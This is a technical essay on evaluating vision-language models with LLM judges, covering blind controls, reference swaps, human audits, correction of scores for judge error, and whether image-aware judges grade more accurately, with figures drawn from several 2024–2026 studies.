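The new judge was better than the old one but still labeled too many responses as mirages. People labeled 420 responses without knowing the judges' verdicts. Both judges caught about 96% of the mirages people identified, but people agreed with only 60% of the new judge's mirage verdicts and 48% of the old one's. Overall agreement with people, corrected for chance, was 0.63 for the new judge and 0.47 for the old one. The human labels were themselves uncertain, since the two annotators disagreed on 99 of the responses.

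The improvement didn't depend on a larger model. GPT-4o-mini, the model behind the old judge, reached 0.79 as a caption-reading judge. However, that figure depends on how the researchers treated unreadable responses. When they counted those as mirages, GPT-4o-mini was the least accurate of the judges.

The old judge would also have exaggerated the benefit of the training. Before training, it put one model's mirage rate at 74%, while the new judge put it at 45% and people put it at 39%. After training, the two judges gave almost the same range of rates across all the models, about 3 to 19%. They probably agreed because the trained models had learned to decline in standard phrases the old judge could recognize, such as "I can't answer this question from this image", so part of the apparent improvement would have come from the models' new wording.

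## Testing whether the grades depend on the image

The image can affect a text-only judge's verdict only through the text the judge receives. The candidate answer contains information from the image if the model used it, and the reference contains some because its writer looked at the image. A developer can test separately whether the answer and the reference depend on the image, then have people check a sample of the grades against the images.

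### Answering without the image

In a blind control, the model being tested answers the questions without the images, while the references, the judge and the judge's prompt stay the same. If many answers still pass, a high score doesn't show that the model can read images. This control is a sensible first test because it needs only another run of the model and no new annotation.

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, the best of their 25 models on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, without the benchmark's images and videos. Its score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%. On questions about still images it fell from 55.6% to 2.4%, but on questions about videos it still scored 11.7%. About four in five of the answers that passed this blind test were therefore to video questions, although these make up less than half of the benchmark. A single blind score can hide a part that is easier to guess, so developers should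 split it by type of question.

GPT-6 Astra answered each of the 522 questions three times. It passed 67 of them at least once, but only four all three times. Guessing would produce a similar pattern, since a model that guessed at random on 77 questions with two possible answers would pass about 67 of them at least once and about ten every time. A model that had memorized some answers, or could work them out from the wording, would tend to pass the same questions each time.

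One of the published blind passes looks like a lucky guess. The question is which side of a man a puck passed on. The blind model answered his left, and the judge accepted this. When the same model could see the scene, it got the question wrong on all three attempts.

Another of the published passes came from clues in the question, which asks what process created a muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing, and what visible evidence supports this. The blind model answered that it was a recent flash flood or debris flow, and cited exposed roots, uprooted trees and broken logs, none of which it had seen. The mud and the rescue workers ruled out most other explanations. The invented evidence also fit, because floods tend to leave the same kinds of debris, so asking for evidence didn't prevent the pass. A vaguer question, such as what happened to this place, would contain fewer clues.

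The instructions to the blind model also affect the result. Guo and colleagues told it not to guess if it lacked information. Of 8,573 failed answers from 24 models that could see the images, only 51 did not commit to an answer. A model that misreads a picture will usually guess, and some of those guesses will be right. The 6.6% therefore probably understates how many of the passes in the normal run were lucky.

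A developer can run a second blind control that asks the model for its best guess every time, and a third that removes the images without telling the model. In experiments by Asadi and colleagues, GPT-5.1 did better when it wasn't told the image was missing than when it was told and had to guess.

In June 2026, Singla and colleagues published blind controls for six open-weight models. Their benchmark has five questions about each of 540 images. One of the five comes from an existing dataset, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the other four. It wrote the hardest of those four from the image alone, without the original question. The table gives the range of scores across the six models.

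| Questions | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40–69% | 5–9% |
| Hardest version | 10–42% | 2–4% |

Blind scores ranged from about 1% to 9% across all five versions, but even a low blind score can be a large part of a low total. On the hardest version, Phi-4 Multimodal scored 10.0% with the image and 3.0% without it, so it could have earned almost a third of its score without using the image. Qwen3.5-9B scored 42.0% with the image and 3.9% without it. The researchers had no budget to run the control on the commercial models, which might be better at guessing from the wording.

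A blind control can't show that the references are right. When people reviewed Gemini's answers to the hardest questions, they corrected 231 of 540 (42.8%). For the other three generated versions, they corrected 12 to 22%. A blind control run before these corrections would probably have looked just as reassuring, because a model that can't see the image is unlikely to match a wrong reference either. A low blind score also doesn't show that the other passes were deserved, since a model can count four puppies correctly from the photo and still invent their breed.

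### Exchanging the references

The next test is whether the judge uses the reference at all. A judge might pass an answer because it sounds plausible, or because the judge would have given the same answer itself. To find out, the developer grades the same answers against references for other images:

1. Collect answers that the judge has passed, from several models.
2. Give each answer the reference and rubric from a similar question about another image. Leave the question and the answer as they were.
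3. Grade the answers again with the same prompt and count how many still pass.
4. Have a person read the remaining passes and set aside those that the new reference really does support.

Suppose 200 answers passed the first time and 20 still pass after the exchange. In 14 of these, the new reference happens to agree with the answer, for instance because both photographs show four dogs. That leaves six wrong passes among 186 answers, or about 3%. If this rate were much higher, the judge would be grading partly on something other than the reference.

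On yes-or-no questions, exchanging references at random leaves the correct answer unchanged about half the time, so the developer should pair each "yes" with a "no". Longer references need a different check. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, from April 2026, used captions that clearly did not fit their photographs. The researchers used a language model to measure each caption's similarity to the photograph's own five captions, and accepted the caption only if all five scores were below 0.2. They then had people check 100 pairs at different levels of similarity. None of the 20 pairs below 0.2 matched, compared with 16 of the 20 pairs above 0.8.

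References that differ this much make the test easier than real grading, where mistakes are often close to the truth. A judge that rejects "17 cm" when the reference is about a red car might still accept it when the reference is 20 cm. A harder version of the test changes one detail in the original reference, such as a number, a color or a side. This would catch a judge like the one in *Frame of Reference*, which sometimes accepted "red bottle" for "blue bottle". A random exchange would probably miss that error, since few other references would mention a bottle.

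Whichever version the developer uses, the exchange shows only that the judge follows the reference, so the result could be just as good even if every reference in the benchmark were wrong.

The April study used a related method to find out where models get their answers. It showed 11 vision-language models photographs with captions that described different scenes, and asked what was in either the image or the caption. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, then decided whether each answer drew on the image, the mismatched caption, or neither, with only the photograph's own captions in place of the image.

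In one case, the photograph showed a football fan in a stadium, but the caption described two blond women taking a picture of themselves. When asked about the image, Qwen2.5-VL-32B repeated the caption almost word for word. The judge could tell from the text alone that the answer came from the caption instead of the image.

To score a model, the researchers set aside answers that drew on neither source, then subtracted the share of answers that drew on the wrong source from the share that drew on the right one. A score of 1 means the model always used the source it was asked about, and 0 means it had no preference. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored close to 1, while the older InstructBLIP-7B scored below 0.

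This judge had to decide which of two texts an answer was closer to, which is a weaker test than deciding whether the answer is right. For a photograph of a very old woman in blue in front of a pile of trash bags, InstructBLIP answered that a girl in a blue uniform was holding a banana. The mismatched caption described girls in uniform holding lacrosse sticks. The judge decided that the answer came from the image, so it counted as correct, although it shares little with the photograph's caption except a person in blue.

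People given the same texts as the judge agreed with it on 88 of 100 answers. In 11 of the 12 disagreements, the judge attributed an answer to the image or the caption when people thought it came from neither. Many of these were very short answers from older models. The judge was therefore more generous to some models than to others, which can distort comparisons between them. The people didn't see the photographs either, so the check tested only the judge's reading of the texts.

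### Checking grades against the images

Someone has to look at the images to find out whether the grades are right. How much this audit reveals depends on what the auditor sees first and what they have to decide.

*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tests whether a misleading sentence can override what a model sees. Half of its 998 images show strange scenes, such as salt in place of sugar for coffee. Given that image and a sentence about sugar in the coffee, GPT-5.1 answered "sugar". Across the 499 strange images, it was right 26.3% of the time with the image alone and 7.9% of the time with a false sentence added. When it described the image without the sentence, then weighed the description against the sentence in a separate step, it was right 84.2% of the time.

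These scores came from GPT-4o-mini, which graded without the images. It received the question, the reference, the model's answer and the accompanying sentence, along with a note of whether the sentence was true, false or irrelevant. It gave each answer 1, 0.5 or 0.

In September 2026, Lai and Huang reported that one of them had checked 719 of these grades with the image in view and accepted all but one, which was for a blank answer. If the sample was fair, that person would probably have rejected fewer than 0.8% of all the grades.

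But the auditor saw the judge's grade before deciding, and accepting a reasonable grade is easier than arriving at the same one independently. The auditor also judged whether the answer matched the reference, not whether it was true of the image. Gemini 3 Flash had written the references, and the researchers had not checked them separately. If a reference was wrong, the auditor could correctly approve a grade that the image contradicted.

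Another check suggests that the grades were less certain than 718 out of 719 implies. A judge regraded 1,799 answers without the accompanying sentence or the note about it. It gave the same grade as before in 90.2% of all cases, but in only 85.7% of those where the sentence was false. Two sets of grades that differ on a tenth of the answers can't both be 99.9% correct. The second judge may have made more mistakes because it had less information. Or many answers may have been borderline, and the auditor would have accepted either grade. An auditor who graded the answers without seeing the judge's decision could have settled this.

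A more informative audit has two steps. The auditor first marks the answer right or wrong using only the image and the question. The auditor then sees the reference and the judge's grade, and explains any disagreement. The judge may have misread the text, the reference may be wrong, or the auditor may have missed something in the image. The second step is necessary because auditors make mistakes too. Someone who glances at the measuring tape in the scissors example could easily read 20 cm and conclude that a correct reference is wrong.

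The sample should include both passed and failed answers, since false acceptances appear only among the passes and false rejections only among the failures. It should also include answers from every model in the comparison.

Human agreement rates can also leave out most of the difficult cases. For Vibe-Eval, Padlewski and colleagues showed annotators the image, the question, the reference and responses from four models. They turned the annotators' ratings into about 20,000 preferences between pairs of responses, including ties, and compared these with the judge's. The judge preferred the same response as the annotators in 94.2% of pairs for normal questions and 97.2% for hard ones.

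These rates exclude every pair that either the judge or the annotators considered a tie. The judge was counted as preferring one answer only if its two ratings differed by at least two points out of five, so it tied on 77.7% of the normal pairs and 80.9% of the hard ones. The agreement rates therefore cover at most 22.3% of the normal pairs and 19.1% of the hard ones. Coverage was probably lower, because the annotators tied on more than 70% of the pairs, and not always on the same ones as the judge.

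The results show that the judge could usually tell a much better response from a much worse one, but not how often it was right about close calls, such as a count that was off by one. Of the two best models, the judge ranked Gemini 1.5 Pro first, while the annotators slightly preferred GPT-4V.

The annotators were not fully independent of the reference either. Padlewski and colleagues found that people tended to rely on it too much on hard questions. If an annotator and a judge both compare an answer with the same text, they can agree even if neither has checked the image. Developers who report an agreement rate should state what share of the answers it covers and whether people graded before they saw the reference.

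### Agreement between judges

Comparing several judges is cheaper than a human audit. When Guo and colleagues compared judges from three companies on answers from five models, the scores from any two judges correlated at 0.98 or higher, and all three ranked the models in the same order. They gave the same verdict on 95.2% of the answers.

The high correlation is partly due to the choice of models, whose scores ranged from about 27% to 54%. With differences that large, judges could disagree by a few points about every model and still produce almost the same ranking. The 95.2% figure is more informative because it concerns individual answers.

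Agreement between judges can rule out some problems, such as one judge favoring models from its own company. Guo and colleagues checked for this after adjusting for each judge's overall strictness. Claude Opus 5 graded its own answers 0.44 points lower than expected and those of Claude Fable 5, from the same company, 1.09 points higher. Neither difference is large enough to suggest favoritism.

But the judges all received the same references and rubrics, so they share any mistakes in them. A more capable judge wouldn't help, since it would follow a wrong reference at least as closely.

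Reviewers corrected 231 of the 540 reference answers in the question set from Singla and colleagues. If they had kept the original answers, three judges that compared every candidate answer with the reference perfectly would have agreed on all 540 questions. But a model that answered every question correctly would have scored only about 57%, assuming that none of the corrections merely changed the wording.

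Agreement between people is stronger evidence when they each look at the image. In the same review, two or three people checked each answer, and they agreed about 98% of the time on whether it was correct. They could still misread the image in the same way, but they could also notice that a reference was wrong, which a text-only judge usually can't.

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

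An audit also makes it possible to estimate what a model's score would be without the judge's errors. Let $a$ be the share of the model's answers that are really right. The judge accepts a share $t$ of the right answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The observed score $p$ is then

$$p=at+(1-a)f$$

and solving for $a$ gives

$$a=\frac{p-f}{t-f}$$

If the observed score is 60% and the judge accepted 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones in the audit, the corrected score is (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or 58.8%.

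Out of 1,000 answers, about 588 would be right and 412 wrong. The judge would reject about 29 of the right answers and accept about 41 of the wrong ones. These errors mostly cancel out, so the observed score would be off by only 1.2 percentage points even though about 70 verdicts would be wrong.

The formula requires error rates measured against the image. If the auditor only checks whether the judge followed the reference, the correction does not account for errors in the references. The judge must also accept right answers more often than wrong ones, or the formula gives no sensible result.

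The way the developer draws the sample matters too. Suppose the auditor checks 100 passed and 100 failed answers and finds that seven of the passed ones are wrong. This 7% is the share of passed answers that are wrong, so it can't be used as $f$, which is the share of wrong answers that pass. This kind of sample allows a simpler calculation. If 60% of all answers passed, 93% of the passed answers were right, and 7% of the failed answers were right, then the true score is 0.60 × 0.93 + 0.40 × 0.07, or about 58.6%. This differs from 58.8% only because of rounding.

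Small audits make the corrected score uncertain. If the judge accepted 10 of 100 wrong answers in the audit, its true rate of false acceptance could be from about 5% to 18%. The corrected score in the example would then be between about 55% and 61%, even if the other numbers were exact. That range is much wider than the correction, so a developer should report the range along with the score.

The judge's error rates can also differ between models. One model may give short answers that are easy to check, while another adds plausible details or stays vague. In this example, the judge accepts 95% of the right answers from both models, but twice as many of model B's wrong answers:

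| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really right | 60% | 57% |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 10% | 20% |
| Score from right answers | 57.0% | 54.2% |
| Score from wrong answers | 4.0% | 8.6% |
| Observed score | 61.0% | 62.8% |

Model A is better by three percentage points, but model B scores higher. A larger benchmark or other judges with the same weakness would produce the same ranking.

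Auditing both models together wouldn't fix the ranking either, because the formula can't change the order of two models when it uses the same error rates for both. If the developer found an average false acceptance rate of 15% and applied it to both, the corrected scores would be 57.5% for model A and 59.7% for model B. With each model's own rates, the formula gives the correct scores, 60% for model A and 57% for model B.

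Each model therefore needs its own audit. Lai and Huang audited about 120 grades for each of their six models. An auditor would need at least 100 wrong answers from each model, and preferably 200, to tell a false acceptance rate of 10% from one of 20%. Good models produce few wrong answers, so the auditor may have to check most of the benchmark to find that many.

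## Whether a judge that sees the image does better

A judge that sees the image could check claims that the reference answer doesn't cover. Padlewski and colleagues tried this for Vibe-Eval in 2024 and found that adding the image did not improve the judge's overall correlation with human preferences. They gave no figures and noted that the image might matter with more work or different prompts or criteria.

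Vibe-Eval was unlikely to show a benefit from letting the judge see the image. Its developers had tried to keep only questions that could be graded against the reference alone, and its annotators also relied on the reference. Reka Core had got the hard questions at least partly wrong when the team wrote them, so as a judge it would probably have misread many of the same images.

A fuller test would grade the same answers with the image alone, a reference alone, both, and neither. Studies that vary the two separately are hard to find. Most of the relevant 2026 experiments gave judges the image but no reference.

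### What the image adds without a reference

In April 2026, *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* introduced the image reliance score, which is a judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. The judge sees a question and two candidate answers, and it is accurate if it chooses the answer that people preferred:

$$\text{IRS}=P\big(f(Q,I,y^c,y^r)=y^c\big)-P\big(f(Q,y^c,y^r)=y^c\big)$$

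Here $f$ is the judge's choice, $Q$ is the question, $I$ is the image, $y^c$ is the answer people preferred and $y^r$ is the other answer. Each $P$ is the share of pairs on which the judge agreed with people. A judge that depends on the image should score high.

The researchers used two collections of answer pairs. The larger one had 7,756 pairs from a benchmark that Chen, Chen and colleagues introduced in *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). On these pairs, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.45% of the time with the image and 65.46% without it, so its image reliance score was only 0.99 points. On the smaller, harder collection, its image reliance score was 3.2 points. Across six judges and both collections, the scores ranged from −1.0 to 4.0, and two judges did slightly better on the larger collection without the image.

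These judges made little use of the image even though they had nothing else to check the answers against. None of them had a reference answer, so the result doesn't show that a reference can replace the image.

A score near zero can also occur when many verdicts change. If the image corrects 11 verdicts out of 100 and spoils 10, the score is one point, although 21 verdicts have changed. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a task where the image was irrelevant. They gave 13 vision-language models four possible labels for whether a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" was figurative or literal in a given sentence, and told them to ignore any image.

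When models labeled idioms, adding an image that matched the meaning of the sentence changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. But the models' agreement with people stayed about the same: 54.4% with no image, 53.7% with the matching image and 54.7% with the misleading one. Although labeling idioms differs from grading answers, the result is a reason to withhold an image that the judge doesn't need.

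### A preference for the more informative answer

The judges in the April study tended to choose whichever answer offered more explanation, facts, context or examples, even when those details conflicted with the image. The researchers call this informativeness bias. In one example, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. One said the image didn't show the name, and the other invented a name and claimed it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the second answer. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it correctly answered that the image didn't show a name.

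To measure the preference, they had GPT-4o decide from the text alone which answer in each pair was more informative. Its choices matched people's on more than 90% of a sample. They then divided the pairs by whether people had preferred the more informative answer.

When GPT-4o could see the image, it agreed with people on 85.3% of the first group but only 26.3% of the second, much worse than tossing a coin. Its overall accuracy looked respectable because the second group made up only 32% of the pairs. If the groups had been the same size, it would have agreed with people about 56% of the time.

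Longer answers are usually more informative, so the researchers also tested pairs of nearly equal length. The gap in GPT-4o's accuracy between the two groups fell from 59.0 points to 44.6, which means length explains only part of the preference.

Removing the image made the preference stronger, by up to 18.6 points, presumably because the judges could no longer check whether the extra details were true. A reference that covers those details should limit the problem. Without one, a text-only judge that compares two answers might still favor "four labradoodle puppies" over "four". Grading each answer separately against fixed criteria avoids rewarding an answer for mentioning the breed just because that makes it sound fuller than the other.

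### Correcting the answers before comparing them

The same researchers proposed a method called BIRCH, in which the judge first turns what it sees into text. It has three steps:

1. The judge rewrites each candidate answer, correcting whatever conflicts with the image and removing unsupported claims with an explanation.
2. It merges the corrected answers into a single text.
3. It compares the original answers with this text and chooses the better one.

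In one example, a candidate identifies an aircraft as a Boeing 747. The judge changes this to "a commercial airliner" and adds that the exact model can't be confirmed. The merged text is meant to cover every detail that either candidate mentions, whereas a reference written in advance may miss some.

The researchers compared BIRCH with two simpler methods. In one, the judge answers the question itself and uses that answer as the reference. In the other, it writes a caption of the image and consults the caption. All four methods in the table use the image. The figures in it show how often each judge agreed with people on the larger collection.

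| Judge | Image alone | Own caption | Own reference | BIRCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6% | 68.0% | 69.2% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 65.3% | 66.7% | 63.2% | 75.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 56.2% | 54.7% | 53.3% | 59.5% |

The two simpler methods made little difference on average because they fixed some errors and caused others. A judge with its own reference became too strict. It correctly rejected the invented park name, but also rejected a correct answer for mentioning the position of a "No Stop" sign, which its reference had left out. A judge with its own caption stayed too lenient and accepted the invented name, because the caption didn't mention whether the park's name was visible.

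Text-only judges produce the same false rejections and false acceptances when a human-written reference is incomplete. The form of the text may explain the difference. A detail missing from a reference seems wrong because the reference looks like a complete answer, while a detail missing from a caption still seems possible because the caption looks like a partial description.

BIRCH reduced both kinds of error. For GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 85.3% to 90.1% when people preferred the more informative answer, and from 26.3% to 45.3% when they preferred the less informative one. With its own reference, GPT-4o's accuracy was 80.7% and 31.8%, respectively.

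Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o was wrong on more than half of the pairs where the more informative answer was worse. Sometimes the judge failed to correct an error in the first step, as when it left a candidate's "5.2 million" in the merged text although the right figure was 5,200 million. In another case, the merged text was reliable, but the judge still chose the more informative answer.

The method also takes about twice as long. With a small model on one graphics processor, an average comparison took 7.47 seconds instead of 3.87. The gains were smaller for weak models, which can't correct what they misread. A developer who already has a human-written reference could include it in the first step, so the judge corrects the candidates against both the reference and the image, but the researchers did not test this.

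### When the judge has both

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, April 2026) tested judges that had both the image and a reference. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote good answers to 600 questions and instructions about images, and people reviewed the answers. The model then introduced errors into the answers, for example by changing a dalmatian to a labrador or placing a book on top of a table instead of under it. People checked that each change was subtle but deserved a lower score.

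Four judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, graded the altered answers in several ways. The table shows the range across the judges for each method's simplest prompt.

| What the judge received with the image | Errors missed | What counted as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 32–44% | The altered answer got the same score as the original |
| The altered and original answers side by side | 13–23% | The judge did not choose the original |
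| The altered answer, with the original as reference | 15–22% | The altered answer got full marks |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because each method defines a miss differently. But in both of the last two rows, the judge had a correct text to compare with the altered one, although it was told which was correct only in the last row.

The last row is surprising because the judges hardly needed the image. Each altered answer differed from the reference only in the error, so a careful comparison of the two texts would have found it. Even with the image, the reference and the answer, the judges gave full marks to between about one in seven and one in five of the altered answers. Some may have detected the change but treated it as unimportant, such as when "a woman in a Tesla" became "a woman in a vehicle".

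The judges' success at catching errors is also less impressive than it seems, because they often penalized harmless changes too. The reviewers had set aside some of the altered answers because the changes were harmless and didn't deserve a deduction. Judges with a reference gave full marks to only 17–26% of these. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave full marks to 17.3% of the answers with harmless changes and 15.1% of those with real errors, so much of its apparent success came from penalizing any difference from the reference.

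Rewording the reference made both judges in this test miss slightly more errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's miss rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8%, and Qwen3.5's rose from 21.8% to 23.1%. In a real benchmark, the candidate and the reference have different authors and usually share less wording than they do in this test.

Khan and colleagues did not repeat the test with the reference but without the image, so their results can't show whether the image made these judges' grading better, worse or no different. The results do show that a judge with both the image and a correct reference can still grade unreliably.

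### Misreading the image and failing to use it

An image-aware judge can accept a false claim because it misreads the image, or because it reads the image correctly but doesn't use that reading when it grades. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, separated the two causes. They gave judges pairs of answers that differed in a visual detail such as a color, a count or a position. Whenever a judge failed to prefer the correct answer, they checked whether it could answer the original question about the image directly.

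| Judge | Correct | Wrong, and misread the image | Wrong, although it could answer the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |

More than half of the errors came from judges that could answer the question themselves. The split is approximate, since a model can answer correctly without noticing the detail the researchers changed. Both judges are small, and larger ones may make fewer errors of either kind.

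A judge that misreads a clock needs a reference from someone who has read it correctly, but one that reads the clock correctly and still accepts the wrong time may do better if the developer asks it about that one claim. Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge to rank correct answers first, answers with a false visual detail second, and answers with both a false visual detail and faulty reasoning last. Its accuracy then rose to 85.7%, and both kinds of error became less common.

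Asking the judge to reason about the image first is a less certain remedy. In 2024, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4V complete three reasoning steps about the image and the instruction before giving its verdict, and the correlation between its scores and people's fell from 0.557 to 0.299. They suggest that a mistake in the early steps carried over into the verdict. But GPT-4V is an old model, and BIRCH, which also has the judge write down what it sees, improved the results of every model in its tests. The benefit seems to depend on how well the judge reads images and whether it checks the claims in the candidate answers.

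Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested how much judges depend on the image by taking it away. They collected questions that required the image and had 26 models score answers to them from 1 to 10, without a reference. They then replaced the image with a black rectangle or with an unrelated picture. The score should fall in both cases, because nothing in the new image supports the answer. They measured the fall as a share of the largest fall possible:

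$$\text{BD}=\text{average of}\;\frac{\max(y-\hat{y},\,0)}{y-1}$$

Here $y$ is the score with the right image and $\hat{y}$ is the score with the wrong one. A fall from 9 to 5 gives 0.5, and a fall from 9 to 1 gives 1.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 0.16 |
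| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.52 |

Models differ greatly in how much their scores depend on the image. Replacing an answer's image with a black one would typically lower a score of 9 points to about 1.7 if Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, but only to about 7.5 if GPT-5.1 was. A developer therefore can't assume that a capable model will use the image when judging.

Some judges might have kept their scores high only because the prompt forced them to give a number. Lee and colleagues tested this by allowing three judges to decline to give a score. The judges declined in 6.5–26% of cases, and the overall results changed little.

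Prompting the judges to inspect the question, the image and the answer separately before combining their findings helped somewhat. The average score across the benchmark's nine tests rose from 0.66 to 0.73 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-5 mini, but barely changed for LLaVA-Critic, a model trained specifically as a judge.

A judge that has a reference can correctly pass some answers on the black-image test. For example, if the reference and the candidate answer are both "four", the judge should pass the answer whatever the image shows. The developer should therefore test such a judge only on visual claims that the reference doesn't cover.

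### Evidence that judges do use images

Images may still be useful to judges. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the images with blank ones for 11 judges. Each judge had to accept or reject, without a reference, answers to questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause hallucinations. The judges were given the answers alone and with three kinds of supporting explanation.

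The researchers measured discrimination, which is how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones regardless of how lenient it is:

$$d'=z(\text{share of wrong answers rejected})-z(\text{share of right answers rejected})$$

The function $z$ converts each share to a position on the standard normal curve. A judge that rejects 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones has a $d'$ of about 1.1, as does a more lenient judge that rejects 40% of wrong answers and 9% of right ones. If a judge rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate, its $d'$ is 0.

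Discrimination was lower with the blank image in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and condition. If the image made no difference, it should have been lower in about half. The 44 results are not independent, since they come from the same judges and questions, and the count doesn't show how much discrimination fell. Still, the count is good evidence that most of these judges got useful information from the images.

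This is consistent with the low image reliance scores from April. Those scores came from predicting which of two answers people preferred, and the text alone offers many clues to people's preferences, such as which answer is more informative. In the October test by Cai and colleagues, each answer was either right or wrong, and one model wrote all of them, so the right and wrong answers probably looked more alike. A judge should gain more from the image when the text contains fewer clues.

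*VisionQ* (2026) is an extreme case because the answers its judges compare are themselves images, produced by different computer vision methods. When the researchers replaced these images with blank tiles or images from another question, every judge's accuracy fell to between 26.9% and 33.0%, close to chance.

A text description can give a judge some of the information in an image, but only some judges can use it. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with models that are now all obsolete. When GPT-4V had neither the image nor a description, the correlation between its scores and people's was 0.299, and a detailed description raised it to 0.435. Gemini's correlation rose only from 0.108 to 0.120, and the correlations for three language models that couldn't read images fell.

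### Choosing a judge

A developer doesn't have to choose one judge for the whole benchmark. VIALS already uses a text-only judge for almost everything and makes a second call with the image for one narrow purpose. The same approach works more generally:

1. Use a text-only judge for every question that the reference settles.
2. Where the answer contains visual claims that the reference doesn't cover, and those claims matter to the grade, give a second judge the image and the reference together.
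3. Send disputes to a person who can see the image.

For questions with settled answers, the cost and the risk that the judge will misread the image are still reasons not to show it, and the mere presence of an image may change a verdict.

Along with its verdict, the text-only judge can return a list of the other claims in the answer, such as the breed of the four puppies. In the second step, a second judge should receive this list with the image, the question and the reference, and decide whether the image supports each claim, contradicts it or does neither. It should not grade the whole answer again. Checking one claim at a time makes the judge less likely to overlook what it can see and less likely to favor fuller answers.

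In this step, the judge can still use the reference to identify which person or object a claim is about. The reference also keeps the judge from reconsidering questions the reference already answers. If the judge sees a clear conflict between the image and the reference, it should report the conflict without changing the grade.

Whether the second step reduces errors depends on how many of the unlisted claims are true. Suppose there are 100 such claims, and the image-aware judge is right about 80% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones:

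| True claims among the 100 | Errors if the judge accepts all | Errors if the image-aware judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 false acceptances | 12 false rejections and 8 false acceptances |
| 90 | 10 false acceptances | 18 false rejections and 2 false acceptances |

The image halves the errors when 60 of the claims are true but doubles them when 90 are. In general, a judge that is equally accurate on true and false claims makes fewer errors than accepting every claim only if its accuracy is higher than the share of claims that are true. A developer who mainly wants to find invented details might tolerate the extra rejections of true claims, since the judge in the second row catches eight of the ten false ones.

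The developer should therefore test the image-aware judge before relying on it. One check is to replace the images with unrelated ones, which should make nearly all the "supported" verdicts disappear. Another is to insert small errors into correct answers, as Khan and colleagues did, and also include harmless rewordings. A judge that marks down both is reacting to differences in wording rather than to the image.

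The developer can also measure what the image adds to the reference. The judge grades the same answers twice, once with the reference alone and once with both, and people grade them from the images to provide a standard for accuracy. The difference in the judge's accuracy is an image reliance score for a judge that has a reference. A small sample is unlikely to show whether the image helps. If the image changes 20 verdicts out of 200, correcting 14 and spoiling six, accuracy rises by four points. But if the image were equally likely to correct or spoil a verdict, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about one time in nine. The developer will probably learn more from reading the 20 changed verdicts than from the score.

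A person should decide when the image-aware judge reports a conflict with the reference, when it can't tell whether an important claim is true, or when its verdict changes between runs. Chen and colleagues suggest involving a person if more than half of several repeated verdicts vary. A stricter rule is practical when there are few such cases. A third model is a poor substitute for the person because models often make the same mistakes. As in an audit, the person should look at the image before seeing any verdicts.

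Most of the cost is people's time. Suppose a benchmark has 5,000 candidate answers, of which 400 need the second step and 60 end in a dispute. At $0.007 per call, the estimate used earlier for VIALS, checking those 400 against the image would cost $2.80, or about twice that if the judge also wrote out corrected answers. If each dispute took 16 minutes, the average time experts spent on a VIALS question, the 60 disputes would take 16 hours. When several disputes concern the same question, the person resolving them can add the missing detail to that question's reference, and the text-only judge can then settle that point for every later model.
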